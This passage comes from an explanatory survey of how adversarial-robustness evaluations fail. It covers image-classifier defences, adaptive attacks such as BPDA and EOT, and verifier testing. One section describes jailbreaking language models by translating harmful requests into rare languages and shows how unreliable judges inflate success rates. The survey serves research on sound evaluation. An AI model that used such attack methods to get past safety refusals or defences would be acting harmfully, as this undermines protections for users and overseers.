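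The choice of test also affects conclusions about whether attacks transfer from one system to another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, criticise the common practice of measuring transfer with untargeted attacks and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A perturbation this large can damage an image so much that many classifiers misclassify it for unrelated reasons. The high success rate then looks like evidence of a shared weakness, even if the classifiers have none.

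Their main alternative is an untargeted test with a budget of 4/255, which limits general damage. They also run targeted attacks at 16/255, because damage alone rarely produces one particular label. Combining the two restrictions is too strict to be useful, since most attacks then succeed on almost no images. All of these tests use only images that every system classifies correctly before the attack.

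Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct white-box attack on the same system. For example, a 20% transfer rate is weak if the direct attack succeeds on 80% of images (a ratio of 0.25), but strong if it succeeds on only 25% (a ratio of 0.8).

Some attacks still transfer under the stricter rules. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which, like DiffPure, clean a picture before a classifier receives it. With a budget of 4/255, attacks prepared on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. General damage to the picture is unlikely to explain this, because the budget is so small. However, all the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker could study in full, so the rate would probably be lower against a system with an unknown classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer,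 since attacks prepared on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Some systems reject an input when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, and may then pass it to a person. A wrong answer does less harm when the system rejects the input, so an attack on such a system should count as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong answer with enough confidence for the system to accept it.

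Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed a training method for this setting. In ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to give attacked pictures their correct label with high confidence. Here it learns to become less certain as the perturbation grows. For a perturbation of size s, a budget ε and K labels, the confidences that the network should learn are

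correct label: λ + (1 − λ)/K
each other label: (1 − λ)/K
where λ = (1 − s/ε)^10

With ten labels and a perturbation at a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, so the correct label should get a probability of 41% and each other label 6.5%. At half the budget, λ is 0.001, and every label should get about 10%. Beyond the budget, the network ideally remains uncertain.

Rejecting every input would prevent all errors, so the threshold needs a constraint. Stutz and colleagues set it so that the system rejects at most 1% of the unaltered pictures that it classifies correctly. They then define the error under attack as

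(images for which the system accepts a wrong answer, before or after the attack) / (images for which it accepts any answer, before or after the attack)

Suppose a classifier gets 100 unaltered pictures right, and the system accepts 98 of these answers. An attack changes the answer on 90 pictures, but only 30 of the wrong answers reach the threshold for acceptance. If the system also rejects the altered versions of the two pictures it originally rejected, the error is 30/98, or about 31%. An evaluator who ignored the threshold would report 90%.

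The difference was about as large in the experiments, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the errors under attack for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03:

| Training | SVHN, threshold ignored | SVHN, with rejection | CIFAR-10, threshold ignored | CIFAR-10, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.9% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 91.0% | 38.5% | 95.0% | 63.0% |

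The confidence-calibrated networks appear to have almost no robustness if rejection is ignored. With rejection, the SVHN network is clearly better than the ordinary adversarially trained one, and the CIFAR-10 network is slightly worse. Rejection also helped against attacks not used in training. On SVHN with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the error was 29.0% for the confidence-calibrated network and 99.4% for the adversarially trained one, which could also reject inputs.

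The relevant column depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants the system to accept a false answer, for example to get past an identity check, the figures with rejection apply. If the attacker only wants to stop the system from working, a rejection is as useful as an error, and the attack would succeed on at least 91% of the SVHN pictures.

An attack that ignores the threshold makes the system look too robust. PGD on cross-entropy is designed only to lower the confidence in the correct label. Suppose the threshold is 60%, roughly its value for the confidence-calibrated network on SVHN. One perturbation lowers the confidence in the correct label to 5% and spreads the rest over the nine wrong labels, none of which gets more than 15%. Another leaves the correct label at 30% but raises a single wrong label to 65%. PGD selects the first because its loss is higher (3.00 versus 1.20).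 The system then rejects the picture, although it would have accepted the wrong label under the second perturbation.

A minimum-norm attack that stops just past the decision boundary would do even worse. No label has a confidence much above 50% there, so the system would reject nearly every picture, and the measured success rate would be close to zero even if the network were very vulnerable.

Stutz and colleagues changed PGD to maximise the model's highest confidence in any wrong label. When they ran several attacks on a picture, they kept the altered version that produced the most confident wrong answer.

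### When a fallible judge decides

Success is harder to establish for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse, and a person or program has to judge that answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into less common languages. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when every answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 2.7% when a language model judged the content. Many of the answers merely translated the request back into English.

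Evaluators also often count a request as broken if any of many tries succeeds. If tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 will succeed about 60% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unaltered requests 100 times each, the success rate was 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% when scored by the model judge.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 60% of requests will count as successful attacks after 90 tries each, even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. Another automatic judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy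 to judge.

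## When does a low success rate only show that the attack was weak?

A low success rate can make a weak defence look strong, because the attack may have missed a harmful perturbation. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### How attacks fail on vulnerable networks

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, so it fails when the gradient carries no information. Suppose someone multiplies the cat's logits of 4, 2 and 1 by 100, which changes none of the network's answers. The confidence in "dog" becomes e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds this confidence to zero and the confidence in "cat" to exactly one. The gradient of cross-entropy is then zero for every pixel, and PGD never leaves its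 starting point.

Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. The gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD became much more effective once they divided the logits by a constant. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same problem in networks that read paper ballots, which often gave one of their two labels a confidence of exactly 100%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways a defence can make gradients useless. The defence may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It may behave randomly, so the gradient differs from run to run. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

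Attacks can also fail when the gradients are fine. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-examined a defence made of several deliberately diverse networks. Its robust accuracy fell from 48% under ten steps of PGD to 0% under a hundred. A bad starting point can also trap the search at a low local maximum of the loss, as happens with rotations. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues therefore recommends at least one test with random starts, and mentions ten starts as an effective number.

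Some attacks find an adversarial example and then discard it. PGD tries to increase the loss, so it can pass through a point that the model misclassifies and end at one where the loss is higher but the answer is right. If the program returns only the last point, it reports a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

### Warning signs

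Several results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% when the budget has no limit.

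An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and any classifier that recognises dogs must change its answer. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1, lets the attacker turn every picture into the same solid grey. The classifier can give that grey picture only one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 10%. If an evaluation reports 40% at this budget, the attack must be faulty.

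Such signs have appeared in published evaluations without being acted on. In the original tests of a defence named Sabre, robust accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of the fast gradient sign method. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) later broke Sabre after correcting one line of its code. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some networks trained with TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, resisted PGD better than they resisted a black-box attack. The problem was more common with small batches and high learning rates, but it also varied between training runs with identical settings, so its absence in one TRADES network does not guarantee its absence in another.

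Carlini and colleagues add a check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate. They warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item.

### Repairing an evaluation

Pintor and colleagues turned warning signs of this kind into six automatic indicators. One samples 100 points extremely close to an image and raises an alarm if the loss there differs from the loss at the image itself by 10% or more on average. Another detects attacks that stopped too early by checking whether the loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.

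They applied the indicators to a CIFAR-10 defence named k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its output jumps when the picture changes slightly, so the gradient at one point says little about the loss nearby. The original PGD test left a robust accuracy of 67% on 100 images. Four indicators raised an alarm:

- The loss was too uneven on all ten pictures checked.
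- On 23% of the pictures, the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it.
- On 11%, the loss was still improving at the end.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still failed on four of ten pictures.

Pintor and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the picture, kept the best attempt instead of the last, and ran more steps. Robust accuracy fell to 9%. Two of the alarms persisted on a few pictures, so 9% may still be too high. AutoAttack's version of PGD, run without these changes, had left robust accuracy at 35% with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the difference of logits ratio loss.

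You can't tell from an alarm how wrong the original figure is. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published networks that were not known to be broken, and the attack failed on some pictures for every network, even with an unlimited budget. They call these evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for five of the networks. On those five, the attack failed on two to five of ten pictures, and a search can get stuck far from the original picture and still find most of the harmful perturbations within 8/255. On the sixth network, by Stutz and colleagues, the attack failed on all ten pictures, and measured robust accuracy was 90%. This is apparently the confidence-calibrated network from the previous section, where an attack with a better loss reduced robust accuracy to about 5% when rejection was ignored.

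### What each attack in AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines four attacks because each one fails badly on some networks. The table shows the robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on five defended networks, with budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, P | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
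| CIFAR-10, Q | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, R | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

The cross-entropy attack looks like the weakest of the four on these networks. P is the network with vanishing gradients, and on Q the attack failed on nearly every vulnerable image. But it was usually the strongest against randomised defences. Its automatic step size also makes it more reliable than ordinary PGD. With the same loss, it beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

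The attack on the logits ratio is the safest single choice. Across 49 networks, robust accuracy under this attack was always less than 12 points above robust accuracy under the best attack on the same network. For each of the other three attacks, the largest gap was between 59 and 89 points.

FAB uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves towards it, instead of maximising a loss. This made it the best attack on R. On k-winners-take-all, these estimates were worthless and FAB broke no pictures. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was the best attack there, which is a warning sign that the network's gradients mislead other attacks. Square Attack was also the best, or tied for the best, on all nine MNIST networks.

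### Combining attacks picture by picture

Suppose a classifier labels eight pictures correctly. One attack makes it mislabel pictures 1 to 4, and another makes it mislabel pictures 4 to 7. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so the average and the maximum of the two rates are also 50%. But together the attacks succeed on seven of the eight pictures, so the true success rate is at least 87.5%. It is 100% if a third attack can make the classifier mislabel picture 8.

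Per-example reporting avoids this error. On k-winners-take-all, robust accuracy is 20.4% under Square Attack, the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, and 18.5% under all four combined. These figures are close because Square Attack alone breaks most of the images that the others can break. Averaging robust accuracy over the four attacks gives 43.0%, more than double the combined figure, and adding a fifth attack that always fails would raise the average further.

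### The same attack in different software

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image. The benchmark kept the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, so an implementation that discards its successes was not penalized. For fixed-budget attacks, it searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

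To calculate the optimality score that Scionis and colleagues later used for their ensembles, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each picture. These give the best known robustness curve. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero. Then

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

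In the ten-image example, clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 20, in units of 1/255, so their product is 16. The area under the best curve is the sum of the eight distances divided by ten, or 5.9. Suppose a weaker attack finds perturbations of 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 for the first seven images and fails on the eighth, and the failure counts as 20. The area under its curve is 7.4, and its optimality is (16 − 7.4) / (16 − 5.9), or 85%. Because optimality is measured relative to the other attacks, a perturbation that all of them miss does not lower any attack's score.

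No attack averaged 100% across the networks, which is another reason to combine several. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. AutoAttack's version of PGD, in the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try small perturbation budgets. The extra starts would do no harm with unlimited queries, so the gap reflects a default poorly suited to the query limit rather than a broken algorithm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the scores were closer, at 97.5% and 77.5%.

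On ImageNet, the original code was the one that did badly, scoring 36.2% in the ℓ2 norm while a third library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the logits ratio. Reporting only the attack and the budget therefore leaves out settings that can determine the result.

### Several errors at once

The DEEPSEC platform compared many attacks and defences under one interface. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) found errors at nearly every stage of the platform's evaluation.

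The most serious problem was that DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested them on the defended ones. It described this as a white-box test, but the attacks used no information about the defences. It also averaged the results over all the attacks, instead of counting a defence as failing on an image when any attack succeeded. Some of these averages combined attacks that used different norms.

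The attack code was faulty too. On an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC also trained its PGD defence for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, which may be why it ranked PGD training below a weaker form of adversarial training.

DEEPSEC replayed only the examples that had already fooled the undefended network, so it compared attacks on different sets of pictures. The LLC attack had 134 such examples, and ILLC, a stronger attack, had 1,000. Against the PGD defence, LLC had a higher success rate than ILLC (39% against 16.3%), but ILLC succeeded on about 163 pictures and LLC on only about 52.

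The published tables showed a standard warning sign of a weak attack. On MNIST, an attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, even though a budget of 0.6 lets an attacker erase the digit completely and draw a faint version of another one.

### Defences that need their own attacks

A fixed set of attacks can't test every defence adequately. Evaluators design an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Athalye and colleagues introduced or adapted two techniques that most adaptive attacks still use.

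The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), deals with operations that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.44 becomes 0.4 and stays there after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero. BPDA runs the defence normally to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. If the loss rises with the rounded value, the attack raises the pixel step by step until it passes 0.45 and rounds to 0.5.

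The second, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), handles randomised defences by averaging gradients over many runs before each step. Suppose five runs give gradients of 5, −3, 2, −4 and 6 for the same pixel. The average is 1.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but an attacker who relied on a single run would darken it in two of the five cases. Croce and Hein used 20 runs per step when they tested nine randomised models, and lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points on seven of them.

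With these methods, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the nine defences they studied from a 2018 conference and partly broke a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

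Wang and colleagues explain that BPDA works well on defences that blur or compress a picture, because these change a clean picture very little. Diffusion purifiers like DiffPure make larger and more structured changes, so treating them as if they did nothing gives a poor gradient. An attack that relies on this gradient will make the defence look strong.

### Recent re-evaluations

The clearest recent case is a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It shows a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the answers of several layers with an operation called CrossMax. For each label, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and keeps a high score, but not the highest. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the defence in stages in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024, corrected 2025), using 100 images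 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each table row after the third adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

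On CIFAR-10, the implied success rate is about 30% for AutoAttack and 87% for the adapted attack. The largest single gain came from removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial examples. Its gradients were misleading, but the examples found without it still worked on the full defence.

A simple test could have revealed the problem in advance. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find one every time, but the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. The defence had looked convincing partly because attacks on it produced perturbations that resembled the target class, which happens with many robust networks but also with some weak ones.

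Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake. Their first attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original picture, so perturbations could be up to ten times too large. The defence's creator found the error. The corrected attack saves the altered pictures, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

DiffPure has also fared badly. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 46.84% in a later test that used full gradients averaged over the defense's randomness, down from the 70.64% first reported. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes. DiffBreak has no ℓp budget, so the 0.0% isn't comparable with the other two figures.

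*TARO* also proposes a new purification method and reports that it keeps 90.10% accuracy under DiffBreak, an attack built to defeat earlier purifiers. Given the history of such defences, the figure needs independent confirmation using an attack designed for the new method.

Adversarial training remains the main exception to this pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says it is still robust in tests but scales poorly to larger networks.

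Language models may eventually do some of the work of adapting attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked for adversarial examples. In early 2025, one agent broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

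### Proofs instead of attacks

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. Certificates avoid this problem because they give a lower bound instead, though a weak verifier makes it too low.

When the proven lower bound on robust accuracy is close to the accuracy measured under attack, the attack was strong enough. Croce and Hein give an example on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In its original evaluation, the network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack to 93.96%, so it can have missed vulnerabilities in at most 0.64% of the test images. When the two bounds are far apart, the gap may come from a weak attack, a weak verifier or both.

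A robustness proof can also be wrong if the verifier, the software that produces it, has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on small networks with hidden adversarial examples that PGD and AutoAttack fail to find. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. An annual verifier competition has adopted the test. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every task in that year's version had a hidden adversarial example, so a verifier that declared a task safe probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a second network design to the test.
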